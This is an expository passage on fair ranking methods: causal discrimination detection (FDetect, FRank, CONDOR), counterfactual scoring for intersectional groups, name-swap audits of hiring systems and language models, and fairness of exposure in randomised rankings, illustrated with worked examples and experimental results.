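Re-ranking and fair weights both measure fairness by counting the members of each group in a list, regardless of how they got there. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, argue that counting can flag a fair ranking as discriminatory and miss one that is. Their example has ten job applicants, five from a favoured race and five from an unfavoured one. One ranker averages each applicant's education and interview marks. The other also adds two points to the average for applicants of the favoured race.

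| Applicant | Race | Education | Interview | Average | Average plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u6 | unfavoured | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| u8 | unfavoured | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| u7 | unfavoured | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| u10 | unfavoured | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| u4 | favoured | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| u5 | favoured | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| u9 | unfavoured | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| u2 | favoured | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| u3 | favoured | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
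| u1 | favoured | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the racial bonus, the race it doesn't favour takes the first four places, so the list fails proportional representation. Adding the bonus makes the list pass, because the first four, six and eight places then all divide evenly between the races. But only the ranker with the bonus uses race. FA*IR would accept both lists, because it only sets minimums for the protected group.

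The example depends on Wu and colleagues' stipulation that education and interview results are objective requirements of the job. If the interviewers had instead marked one race two or three points too low, a bonus for that race would correct this, as the extra three points for every woman were meant to do among the eight university applicants. Education can also reflect unequal schooling, in which case a ranker that never uses race still passes on an earlier disadvantage. The table of marks is the same in each case, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

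### Arrows, interventions and paths

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a loop. For the eight university applicants, arrows might run from sex to each of the three marks, and from each mark to the score. There is no arrow from sex to the score because the formula adds up only the marks.

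The graph lets us distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Applicants who took a preparation course may have higher marks partly because richer families buy courses, so comparing them with other applicants mixes the effect of the course with that of family income. The intervention do(course = yes) gives everyone the course and leaves everything else to work as before, so taking the course no longer depends on family income. The total effect of a variable is the difference in the average outcome between two interventions that set it to different values.

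A path-specific effect is the part of that difference transmitted along chosen paths in the graph. The men's average score is three points higher than the women's, with grades accounting for 0.5 points, the verbal test for 0.75 and maths for 1.75. If sex causes these gaps and the marks don't influence each other, these contributions are the effects along the three paths, and the direct effect is zero.

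*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, applies this idea to loans. A lender that considers race creates the path race → loan, while one that refuses applicants from certain postcodes, known as redlining, creates the path race → postcode → loan. In the ranking version, direct discrimination is the effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the score. Indirect discrimination is the effect along all paths that pass through a "redlining attribute", which the user has to specify. If the user specifies postcode but not education, the path race → postcode → education → score counts as discrimination, but race → education → score is acceptable.

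### From places to effects

Places in a ranking cannot go straight into a causal graph, because one person's rise pushes somebody else down. Wu and colleagues therefore convert them to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests between pairs. It gives each candidate i a score s(i) such that

P(i ranks above j) = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j))

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of ranking higher, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Gradient descent adjusts the scores in small steps to make the observed ranking as probable as possible. With only one ranking, however, it never reaches a best set of scores, because doubling the distance between all the scores always makes the observed order more probable. The spacing therefore depends on when the calculation stops.

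The PC algorithm then learns the graph. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two variables are independent when certain others are held fixed. It then directs the remaining links where the pattern of dependence allows. Finally, the method fits a normal distribution to the scores of each type of candidate.

Let c⁺ be the favoured group and c⁻ the unfavoured one. A profile q is a combination of values of the other variables that have arrows into the score. If μ(c, q) is the average score of people in group c with profile q, and P(q | c) is the share of group c with that profile, then

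- Total effect = Σ [μ(c⁺, q) · P(q | c⁺) − μ(c⁻, q) · P(q | c⁻)]
- Direct effect = Σ [μ(c⁺, q) − μ(c⁻, q)] · P(q | c⁻)
- Indirect effect = Σ μ(c⁻, q) · [P(q | c⁺) − P(q | c⁻)]

where each sum runs over all profiles. The direct effect compares people with the same profile in different groups. The indirect effect keeps the scoring of the unfavoured group and changes only how common each profile is. This formula applies when every path except the direct arrow counts as unfair. If only some do, a longer formula lets the variables at the start of unfair paths respond as if the candidate belonged to the favoured group, and leaves the others as they were.

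For the ten job applicants with the bonus, the average score is 4.1 for the favoured race and 4.0 for the other, a total effect of 0.1. The direct effect of race is 2, and its indirect effect through education and interviews is −1.9. Counting each group's places in the ranking reflects only the total effect, which is small because the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

The total effect here equals the gap between the group averages, because the method assumes that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. Causal analysis is needed to split that gap, but this takes more data than the example has. No two applicants of different races have the same pair of marks, so we can't compare them directly. We know the direct effect is 2 only because we know the formula, which an auditor usually doesn't.

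### Correcting the scores

The detection algorithm, FDetect, divides each effect by the favoured group's average score and reports discrimination if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Wu and colleagues set τ at 5%, a level that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission treats as significant for gender pay gaps. A percentage makes sense for pay, which has a natural zero, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding ten to all of them leaves every probability unchanged but shrinks the percentage.

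FDetect checks for discrimination against either group, so it would report the extra three points for women as direct discrimination against men. Someone who thinks the marks understate women's ability would have to include that belief in the graph, for instance by making true ability a separate variable from the mark that measures it.

If FDetect finds discrimination, a second algorithm called FRank chooses new averages μ′ that minimise

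Σ (μ(c, q) − μ′(c, q))² / σ(c, q)²

while keeping the direct and indirect effects within the threshold in both directions. Here σ is the spread of scores within each type. Everyone of the same type gains or loses the same number of points, so their order among themselves never changes. FRank then sorts everyone by the new scores.

Two groups with the same average score can have different chances of reaching the top, because the group with the wider spread will take more of the top places. Wu and colleagues proved that a small enough direct effect on scores also limits the direct effect on selection above a cut-off, but they assume equal spreads and a cut-off above every profile's average.

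### The German credit experiments

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 loan applicants from the German credit data, using eight attributes. Age was the protected attribute and housing the redlining attribute. They made one ranking by summing all eight attributes and another by summing the other seven without age, so they knew which kinds of discrimination each contained. A third ranking ordered applicants by loan size, and they did not know in advance what discrimination it contained.

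They compared FRank with FA*IR and with FairGen, the coin-tossing procedure on which FA*IR is based. The last column measures how far each method changed the original order.

| Ranking | Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | None | 23.1% | 5.5% | 0 |
| | FRank | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24,602 |
| | FA*IR | 7.7% | 6.6% | 13,882 |
| | FairGen | 23.4% | 6.4% | 11,150 |
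| All except age | None | 2.6% | 6.1% | 0 |
| | FRank | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5,851 |
| | FA*IR | 2.2% | 6.1% | 231 |
| | FairGen | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19,483 |
| Loan size | None | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0 |
| | FRank | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0 |
| | FA*IR | 0.3% | 1.3% | 143 |
| | FairGen | 25.0% | 1.2% | 20,806 |

FDetect correctly classified both rankings with a known answer, but only narrowly. In the ranking without age, it estimated a direct effect of 2.6% when the true effect is zero. That error is larger than the margins by which the two indirect effects, 5.5% and 6.1%, exceeded the threshold.

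The clearest result is that FairGen, by mixing the age groups evenly, raised the direct effect of age in the loan-size ranking from 0.5% to 25%, much as the two-point bonus did for the ten job applicants. FA*IR's test rejected all three original rankings, at the third, fifth and twentieth places. Wu and colleagues consider the last rejection, of the loan-size ranking, misleading, but nobody knows whether that ranking is free of discrimination, and a test of representation isn't designed to measure causes.

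FRank's meeting the threshold is weaker evidence, because its designers scored every method with the same measure and kind of graph that FRank uses. On the ranking by all attributes, FRank changed the order more than either rival did, though its designers describe its utility loss as relatively small. With the threshold relaxed to 10%, FRank changed the order about as much as FA*IR, at 14,370, and left a larger direct effect.

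The figures for changes in order are doubtful. The paper gives two distances, Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, and swaps their labels between tables. The table here shows the smaller of the two. The footrule distance should always be between one and two times the Kendall's tau distance, but the figures break this rule under either labelling, so they are at best a rough guide to which method moved people more.

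### CONDOR: an audit without a graph

An outside auditor may know the candidates' details and their final order but have no access to the ranker. Ferrara's thesis includes CONDOR, a method for this situation developed with three co-authors. The auditor lists the protected attributes and the task-relevant features. CONDOR then tests whether rank depends on the protected attributes among people with the same values for those features.

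CONDOR first calculates how similar each pair of candidates is in features, in protected attributes and in rank. It then uses a flexible regression to remove from the protected-attribute and rank similarities whatever the features can predict. The correlation between the remainders gives a score from 0 to 1. To judge whether the score is high, CONDOR trains a model to predict the protected attributes from the features and uses it to generate 1,000 artificial versions of the protected attributes, which cannot have influenced the ranking. It calculates a score for each version and reports a dependence if at most 5% of these scores are at least as high as the real one.

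A second test checks whether rank and the protected attributes are related when the features are ignored. Together, the two tests give four possible results.

| | Related overall | Unrelated overall |
|---|---|---|
| Still related given the features | Direct influence | "Causally impossible" |
| Unrelated given the features | Indirect influence | No influence |

The job applicants with the two-point bonus fall in the table cell marked "impossible", because race and rank are almost unrelated overall but clearly related once education and interviews are held fixed. The proof behind the table assumes that any open path between two variables produces a detectable association. This assumption fails when the effects of two paths cancel out.

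Ferrara tested CONDOR on COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants, and on Adult, with 48,842 American census records. The score for each dataset combined a prediction from the task-relevant features with one from the protected attributes. On COMPAS, CONDOR reported no influence while the protected attributes' prediction had less than half the weight, and direct influence as its weight grew, with some verdicts of indirect influence in between. Ferrara counts the no-influence verdicts as correct, but a weight of 0.4 is a real influence. Still, predictions from sex or race alone probably vary too little to change many people's ranks. On Adult, where the protected attributes predict income strongly, CONDOR reported direct influence.

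As a further check, the researchers replaced the protected attribute with random noise. CONDOR correctly found no discrimination, while two of the three rival tests gave false positives. This is good evidence that CONDOR doesn't find bias everywhere.

The last experiment used the outcomes recorded in five real datasets as rankings. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race in the Adult dataset showed a direct one. The ranking there was whether a person earned more than $50,000, so no single ranker produced it. "Direct" can only mean that the 12 listed features don't explain the relationship between race and income. If race affects inherited wealth, and wealth affects income, CONDOR would report direct influence even if every employer ignored race.

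Holding features fixed can also create an association between a protected attribute and rank. Suppose a maths test understates women's ability, and an employer ranks people by the test and an interview that is not in the data. Women are then more able on average than men with the same maths mark, so they do better in the interview and rank higher. CONDOR therefore reports a direct influence of sex, although the employer did not use sex in the ranking. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) warns of this kind of error, which arises from conditioning on a variable with two causes. Ferrara's proof avoids it by assuming that the ranker used only the listed features and protected attributes.

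### Whether the graph is right

Wu and colleagues' method requires a causal graph as well as a list of features, and the algorithms that learn such graphs often disagree. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the Adult data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. GES also found the direct arrow but no path from race to salary, a relationship that CONDOR called direct. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found one complete path to salary from marital status and none from race, sex or age. Zanna and colleagues caution that a missing path in a learned graph doesn't show that race has no effect.

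Even a single algorithm may not produce a single causal graph. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports for the same data that PC and GES frequently leave some links without a direction. Someone then has to choose the directions.

These choices can change the estimated effects. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared an expert's graph with a learned one for 299 heart-failure patients. The estimated direct effect of sex on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with the learned one, and the indirect effect was −4.5% and +5.0%, respectively. The changes of sign mean little because the estimates from the expert's graph were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More tellingly, all but one of the variables that had carried part of the indirect effect became background causes in the learned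 graph. The expert's graph was not a reliable benchmark either, as it came from one person and contained loops.

The assumption that the protected attribute has no causes is reasonable for sex at birth, but less so for race as recorded in a dataset. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives birthplace as an example of a variable that can be related to both the protected attribute and the outcome, and adds a "spurious" effect to the direct and indirect ones. Wu and colleagues' formulas would count this spurious effect as part of the effect of race. Selection into the pool can cause a similar problem even for sex, for example if only unusually well-prepared women apply.

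Some effects cannot be calculated even when the graph is correct. Suppose race affects which school a person attends, and school affects the score both directly and through postcode. If only the path through postcode is unfair, the arrow from race to school is part of both a fair path and an unfair one, and the formula cannot treat it as both. For such cases, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) gives upper and lower bounds on the indirect effect in yes-or-no decisions. Wu and colleagues left the extension to rankings for later.

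Someone must still decide which paths are unfair. If the university considers the maths path unfair, it can most simply ignore the maths mark. Applicants b and d then have 9 points, c has 8, e has 6 and f has 5, so the same four people get interviews. If it also considers the verbal path unfair, only grades remain, and e and f tie, so dropping marks can't put f ahead of e. A counterfactual score, which estimates what f would have scored as a man, could put her ahead without discarding any marks, but it depends on the same choice of paths.

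## Ranking candidates by counterfactual scores

FRank adjusts average scores just enough to bring the effects of a protected attribute below a threshold. In *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) try to remove the unfair effects completely. They rank people by counterfactual scores, which a causal model estimates each person would have had if everyone belonged to the same group. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they start from known scores instead of inferring them from a ranking, and the user draws the causal graph instead of having an algorithm learn it. They also include several protected attributes in the model, so it can represent intersectional groups such as Black women.

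### The equations

Their main example is the moving company that ranks workers partly by their ability to lift weights. Gender (G) and race (R) can affect the score (Y) directly or through lifting ability (X), which makes lifting ability a mediator:

X = f_X(G, R) + e_X

Y = f_Y(X, G, R) + e_Y, where f_Y(X, G, R) = β₀ + β₁X + η₁G + η₂R + η₃GR

Let G be 1 for women and R be 1 for Black applicants, and 0 otherwise. The terms e_X and e_Y are the parts of each person's lifting ability and score that the model doesn't predict. The product GR is 1 only for Black women. Without it, if being a woman lowered the score by two points and being Black lowered it by one, the modeled loss for Black women would have to be exactly three.

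The user estimates the coefficients from the data and chooses a reference group with values g′ and r′, usually the most disadvantaged one. If the company considers lifting ability a legitimate basis for hiring, X is a resolving mediator and keeps its observed value:

Y′ = f_Y(X, g′, r′) + e_Y

If X is non-resolving, the method first works out what each person's lifting ability would have been:

X′ = f_X(g′, r′) + e_X

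Y′ = f_Y(X′, g′, r′) + e_Y

A mediator can also be resolving for only one attribute. To accept differences in lifting ability between the sexes but not between races, the company would compute X′ by changing r and keeping each person's own g.

Subtracting Y from Y′ cancels the personal remainders, so everyone in the same intersectional group gains or loses the same number of points. This adjustment covers only the direct effect in the resolving case, but also includes β₁ times the group's gap in lifting ability in the non-resolving case. The order within each group therefore stays the same, and the choice of reference group doesn't affect the overall ranking. Neither result holds if lifting ability counts for more in one group than in another. American employers who add points by group face the legal risk that the Supreme Court described in *Ricci*.

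### What the method guarantees

Yang and colleagues call a ranking τ counterfactually fair if changing a person's group in the model would not change their chance of getting any given place. Writing A for the protected attributes together, this means that for every place k, every x and every pair of groups a and a′,

P(τ(Y with A set to a) = k | X = x, A = a) = P(τ(Y with A set to a′) = k | X = x, A = a)

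with random tie-breaking and any resolving mediators held fixed.

The guarantee holds because the method converts everyone to the reference group before sorting, so the scores differ only in resolving mediators and personal remainders. Under the model's assumptions, the remainders don't depend on group, so a person's original group no longer matters. The guarantee requires a correct causal model whose effects can be identified from the available data, and it is only approximate when the user has to estimate the model's equations.

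### The eight applicants

Eight people are far too few to estimate a causal model, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose sex is the only protected attribute, women are the reference group, and none of the marks is resolving. Each man then loses three points, the whole gap between the men's and women's averages. This gives the same ranking as adding three points to every woman's score, so the university interviews b, d, c and f.

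If the university accepts school grades as legitimate, it has to estimate how much of the gap they explain. Within each sex, one extra grade point is associated with a total score about 1.71 points higher. The men's grades are half a point higher on average, which explains 0.86 points of the gap and leaves 2.14 unexplained. Applicant e's score drops to 7.86, just below f's, and the same four people get interviews.

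Accepting the maths mark instead would reverse this. Within each sex, one extra maths point is associated with two more points in total. The men's lead of 1.75 in maths therefore accounts for 3.5 points, which is more than the gap. The method would therefore add half a point to each man's score and select the original four.

Adding race produces six groups. Four have only one member, whose score is therefore the group average. If nothing is resolving and Black women are the reference group, c, f, k and l would all receive k's score of 7. Applicant d would have 10.5 and b would have 9, leaving four people tied for two interviews. The method needs enough people in every group to separate individual differences from group effects.

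Stoyanovich and colleagues classify this method as assuming that groups are equal underneath, which fits the non-resolving case. But if the university accepted all three marks, the method would leave the scores unchanged, because each score is the sum of those marks.

### The moving company and racial quotas

Yang and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to the moving company. Women were weaker lifters on average, and being a woman or being Black also directly lowered an applicant's score. White men made up 40% of applicants but 62% to 64% of the top 50, 100 and 200 places. Black men made up 23% of applicants and 27% or 28% of those places. White women made up 23% of applicants but 6% of those places, and Black women made up 14% of applicants but between 3% and 9% of those places.

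The counterfactual ranking that treats lifting ability as a resolving mediator lowered White men's selection rate to just over 1. A rate of 1 means that a group's share of the list equals its share of the pool. Women's rates stayed lower than men's, as intended, but Black men's rate rose to 1.5. This is surprising because the simulation gives race no effect on lifting ability, so removing race's direct effect should have left Black and White men with equal rates. Yang and colleagues do not explain why the correction overshot.

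Yang and colleagues compared the counterfactual ranking with a quota that takes the highest-scoring Black and White applicants in proportion to their numbers. The quota equalised selection rates by race with almost no utility loss, while the counterfactual ranking lost at most 1%. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020), gives losses of 3% to 4% for the counterfactual ranking. Setting a quota for race but not for sex relies on the same judgement as treating lifting ability as resolving, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the causal model makes that judgement explicit.

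Quotas and counterfactual scores can differ more when one group has both an advantage and a penalty. In a variant from the earlier version, Black applicants are slightly better lifters but still lose points directly because of their race. A quota limits them to their share of the pool. The counterfactual ranking removes the penalty but keeps the advantage, so it selected Black applicants at higher rates than the quota, and it lost between 2% and 10% of utility.

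Another variant adds age, which lowers lifting ability and scores from about age 45. Under the racial quota, selection rates still dropped sharply around age 50. The counterfactual ranking largely removed that drop, with a utility loss of at most 1%. The method therefore handled a continuous attribute several years before *Fair Bubble Sort*.

### Prior arrests and medical visits

The COMPAS experiment ranked 4,162 Black and White defendants with at least one prior arrest from lowest to highest predicted risk, as if to choose people for release or support. The mediator, the number of prior arrests, can be treated as resolving, which accepts a person's arrest record as a legitimate basis for the decision, or as non-resolving, which assumes that the record itself reflects discrimination.

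The shares in the third column are for lists of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The last two columns show which groups appear in the top 500 of each counterfactual ranking, according to the 2020 version.

| Group | Share of defendants | Share of list, sorted by score | Top 500, arrests resolving | Top 500, arrests non-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 25% | 33–38% | absent | absent |
| Black men | 59% | 46–49% | present | present |
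| White women | 6% | 7–8% | present | absent |
| Black women | 10% | 8–10% | present | present |

When arrests were non-resolving, only Black defendants made the top 500, although all four groups came close to proportional representation in the longer lists. Utility loss was 3% to 10%, compared with 3% to 8% when arrests were resolving.

The coarse scale probably explains part of this result. COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the estimated racial gap were 1.5 points, a White defendant with the lowest possible score would have a counterfactual score of 2.5 and rank behind every Black defendant who scored 1 or 2. A ranking can therefore satisfy the causal definition and still exclude a group from the top.

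The 2020 version also ranks 15,675 people from the American medical survey by their use of medical care, to decide who should get extra help. In the list sorted by score, White women had the highest selection rate and Black women the lowest. Counterfactual scores made the rates much more even. They also reduced utility by 13.6% to 18.8%, because a few people used far more care than everyone else.

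This model lets the effect of age follow a different curve in each group, so the adjustment is no longer a fixed number of points. Average ages in the original top 50 ranged from 46 for Black men to 71 for White women, compared with a range of 55 to 70 in the counterfactual top 50. Yang and colleagues also tried a racial quota here and say that choosing between the two rankings requires knowing why the groups use different amounts of care.

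### Training a ranker on counterfactual data

Counterfactual scores can also be used to train a ranker. Yang and colleagues trained ListNet, a standard ranking model, on corrected data and tested it on both corrected and unadjusted data. The table shows average precision, which measures how well the model's top places match the true ones.

| Data and mediator | No correction | Only training data corrected | Training and test data corrected |
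|---|---|---|---|
| Moving company, resolving | 77% | 68% | 83% |
| Moving company, non-resolving | 77% | 27% | 91% |
| COMPAS, resolving | 63% | 58% | 79% |
| COMPAS, non-resolving | 63% | 50% | 74% |

The drop to 27% occurred because the model learned from lifting scores with the effect of sex removed, then had to rank people whose lifting scores still contained it. The fairness guarantee doesn't cover unadjusted test data.

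Adjusting new applicants' data requires knowing their protected attributes. Rus, de Rijke and Yates (*Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, 2023) avoided this by correcting only the training data. They used online biographies from 28 occupations and scored each by how closely its text matched the job title. They grouped people by gender and by nationality inferred from names.

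A single causal model for all occupations failed because the direction of bias varies between jobs. It mostly raised the share of European men, including among surgeons and software engineers. Separate models for each occupation worked better. For yoga teachers, the share of women with African, Asian or Latin American names in the top ten fell from 52% to 24%, close to an equal share of 25%. For software engineers, their share rose from zero to 6%.

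Rus and colleagues conclude that training on corrected data can improve diversity without harming performance, but it did not always help the group that needed it. For attorneys, the same group of women held 2% of the top ten without correction, none when only the training data were corrected, and 6% when both the training and test data were corrected. For accountants and architects, correcting only the training data did not change their share.

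### Hidden causes and the choice of graph

The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the score. Suppose heavy policing in some neighbourhoods increases people's arrest counts, and living there also affects their answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. The model would then attribute some of the neighbourhood's effect to arrests and misestimate the racial gap that remains when arrests are held fixed. The assumption is more likely to fail as mediators are added, because it must hold for each of them.

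Yang and colleagues accept that the assumption is generally untestable, though evidence can sometimes refute it. They argue that any technical approach to intersectional fairness needs assumptions at least as strong, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes the world is already fairer, for example by treating mediators as resolving. This is a good answer to someone who thinks sorting by score needs no justification, but it is less convincing against quotas, which don't require any claim about what anyone would have scored.

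One alternative is to report a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does this for COMPAS by sampling many causal models that fit both the data and a causal graph that allows for hidden causes. Some ranges are too wide to be useful. The indirect effect of being male on the chance of a score above five lies between −6 and +17 percentage points, so even its direction is uncertain.

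The range for race is much narrower. Being African-American is associated with a 23 to 28 percentage point greater chance of a high score. But the graph, learned partly from the data, has no causal path from race to the score, so under this graph the association comes entirely from common causes. Yang and colleagues' graph assumes that race affects the score both directly and through arrests, so their method treats the gap as an effect of race. Under the first graph, there would be no effect of race to remove. Allowing for hidden causes doesn't resolve this more basic disagreement, because each range depends on its graph.

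### What one person would have scored

Even a correct graph and a perfect experiment would not reveal an individual's counterfactual score, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. For the same reason, the data determine only upper and lower bounds on the share of people whom a treatment harms through a given path, the quantity studied in *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026).

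The eight applicants show how wide such bounds can be. The women scored 11, 8, 7 and 4, and the men 14, 12, 10 and 6. Suppose the men's scores are exactly those the women would have had as men, but we don't know which score belongs to which woman. The women would then gain three points on average. If their order stayed the same, each would gain between two and four points. But if d's 11 became a 10 and f's 8 became a 6, half the women would score lower as men.

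Rank preservation is the assumption that everyone keeps their relative position. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses a version of it as a basis for individual counterfactuals. Under rank preservation, f would have scored 12 as a man. Yang and colleagues' equations keep her half a point above her group's average, which gives 11. Both scores put her ahead of e, but neither follows from the data alone, so it is safer to describe counterfactual scores as group corrections than as facts about individuals.

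### What it means to change someone's race

Some critics object to treating race or sex as a cause at all, because nobody could change these defining traits and leave the person otherwise the same. If candidate f had been a man from birth, her upbringing, schooling and interests might have been different, and it's unclear which of those differences the counterfactual is meant to include.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of components that researchers can study separately. These include a person's name, neighbourhood and treatment by teachers, some of which can change. Yang and colleagues hope that causal models can separate these components under the right conditions. They call their own model a simplified approximation and say people should discuss it inclusively before anyone uses it to declare an algorithm fair. Separating the components makes the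 causal question more precise, but a single variable for race still combines them all.

### Swapping names on applications

A researcher can actually change one component, the applicant's name, by sending an employer two otherwise identical applications. In the best-known field experiment of this kind, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same test on hiring software, including large language models.

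In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to advance applicants to a phone screening, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Most of the models released from 2024 to April 2026 favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed no clear gap. The models judged one applicant at a time, so the results do not show how they would rank a shortlist.

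In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, which rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, a follow-up with more data ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black-sounding names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured.

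Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the most obvious ranking test, which compares applications that differ only in their names, doesn't work. Given four such applications, the models always ranked them as tied, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many lists.

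A name is an imperfect signal of race because it can also suggest social class, and models may not associate every name with the intended race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, therefore treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for signals from names, not as applicants' actual demographics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, so a model that passes a test with names could still respond differently to dialect.

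Name-swapping has a major advantage over Yang and colleagues' method. It needs no model of how race affects lives, because the researcher actually changes the name. But it measures only the direct effect of the name on the decision, with everything else in the application held fixed, so it treats all of an applicant's marks and experience as resolving. If f applied under a man's name, her score would still be 8, because the university's formula adds up only her marks. The formula would therefore pass any such test, despite the three-point gap between the sexes.

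Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) overlook this limit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* when they write that counterfactual fairness "maps almost directly" onto such audits. The team, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, added cues about sex, age, residence, language or disability to the résumés of 100 fictitious candidates for five jobs. The shortlists stayed within the team's tolerance for every cue, though some changes in rank were borderline. This is evidence that the cues themselves had little effect on who made the shortlist, but the test cannot show whether discrimination had already affected the qualifications on real candidates' résumés.

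## Equalising exposure with randomised rankings

Counterfactual scores require an explanation of why one group scores lower, whereas exposure methods usually accept the scores as they are and compare how much attention each group receives. A ranking can distort attention even when every score is right, because two applicants of almost equal merit cannot share a place. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues classify this as a technical bias because it comes from the ranking system itself.

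Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate it with six applicants for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person relevant. It is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the three men and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three women, so sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Under the logarithmic discount, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. A 4% gap in relevance has become a 45% gap in exposure. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but their own formula gives 45%.)

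### Three conditions and a linear program

Singh and Joachims rank at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Let P(i, j) be the probability that candidate i gets place j, and v(j) the share of users who look at place j, which they set to 1/log(j + 1). Then

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) · v(j), summed over all places j

They propose three conditions for comparing two groups:

- **Equal exposure.** The groups have the same average exposure.
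- **Exposure proportional to merit.** Average exposure divided by average merit is the same for both groups.
- **Clicks proportional to merit.** Average expected clicks divided by average merit is the same for both groups, where a candidate's expected clicks are exposure times relevance.

"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" defines three fairness constraints, called demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The name "disparate treatment" can mislead, because a ranker that never uses group membership can still violate that constraint.

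Writing u(i) for merit, the task is to maximise

Σ u(i) · P(i, j) · v(j), summed over all candidates i and places j

while every row and column of P sums to 1, no entry is negative, and

Σ f(i) · P(i, j) · v(j) = 0

The chosen condition determines the numbers f(i). For equal exposure among the eight university applicants, f is 1/4 for each man and −1/4 for each woman. The second condition divides each value by the average merit of the candidate's group, and the third also multiplies it by the candidate's own merit.

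The objective and constraints are linear in P, so standard software finds the best solution quickly. Eight people can be ranked in 40,320 orders, but P has only 64 entries. The assignment matrix of Celis and colleagues had the same shape but contained only ones and zeros.

A site can't display a table of probabilities, so the last step converts P into rankings. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted average of rankings. To find them, an algorithm picks a ranking that uses only cells with positive probability, gives it a weight equal to the smallest value in those cells, subtracts that weight from each of them, and repeats. For N candidates, (N − 1)² + 1 rankings are always enough. The site then draws one ranking for each search, using the weights as probabilities. The fairness condition holds on average over these draws, but a single ranking may be far from satisfying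 it.

### What the experiments found

Before correction, the men among the six job applicants received 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of merit as the women. Equal exposure required a mixture of two rankings and lowered discounted utility by 0.4%. Making exposure proportional to merit required a mixture of three rankings and lowered utility by less.

Equal exposure reduces utility only slightly here because the applicants are almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims point out that if the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the method would produce the same mixture, with a poor match in roughly every second position. By their formula, the utility loss would be about 21%.

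They also ranked 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as merit. Sorting by rating put the second source's top article fifth, and requiring equal exposure moved it to first or second. Exposure was already almost proportional to merit, so the second condition changed little. The third greatly reduced the gap in clicks relative to merit, with a loss of ranking quality between those of the other two. These small demonstrations show how the conditions affect rankings, but they didn't test how employers or readers would respond to the new lists.

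### The eight applicants

When the university sorts its eight applicants by score, the men's average exposure is 0.60 and the women's is 0.39, a ratio of 0.65. This is well short of equal exposure. But the women average 7.5 points and the men 10.5, so exposure proportional to merit would give a ratio of 0.71. Per point of score, women receive 0.91 times as much exposure as men.

The results differ because the three-point gap justifies most of the gap in exposure under the second condition but is irrelevant under the first. If the university believed that every woman's mark was three points too low, the corrected averages would be equal and both conditions would require the same thing.

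The third condition is the strictest for this list, with a ratio of 0.62. Merit counts twice in expected clicks, since high scorers get better places and also attract more clicks in any given place. A lower-scoring group therefore needs more than its proportional share of exposure to meet the condition. If each applicant were treated as a separate group, the condition would require equal exposure for everyone, whatever their merit. Singh and Joachims doubt that the condition makes sense for individuals.

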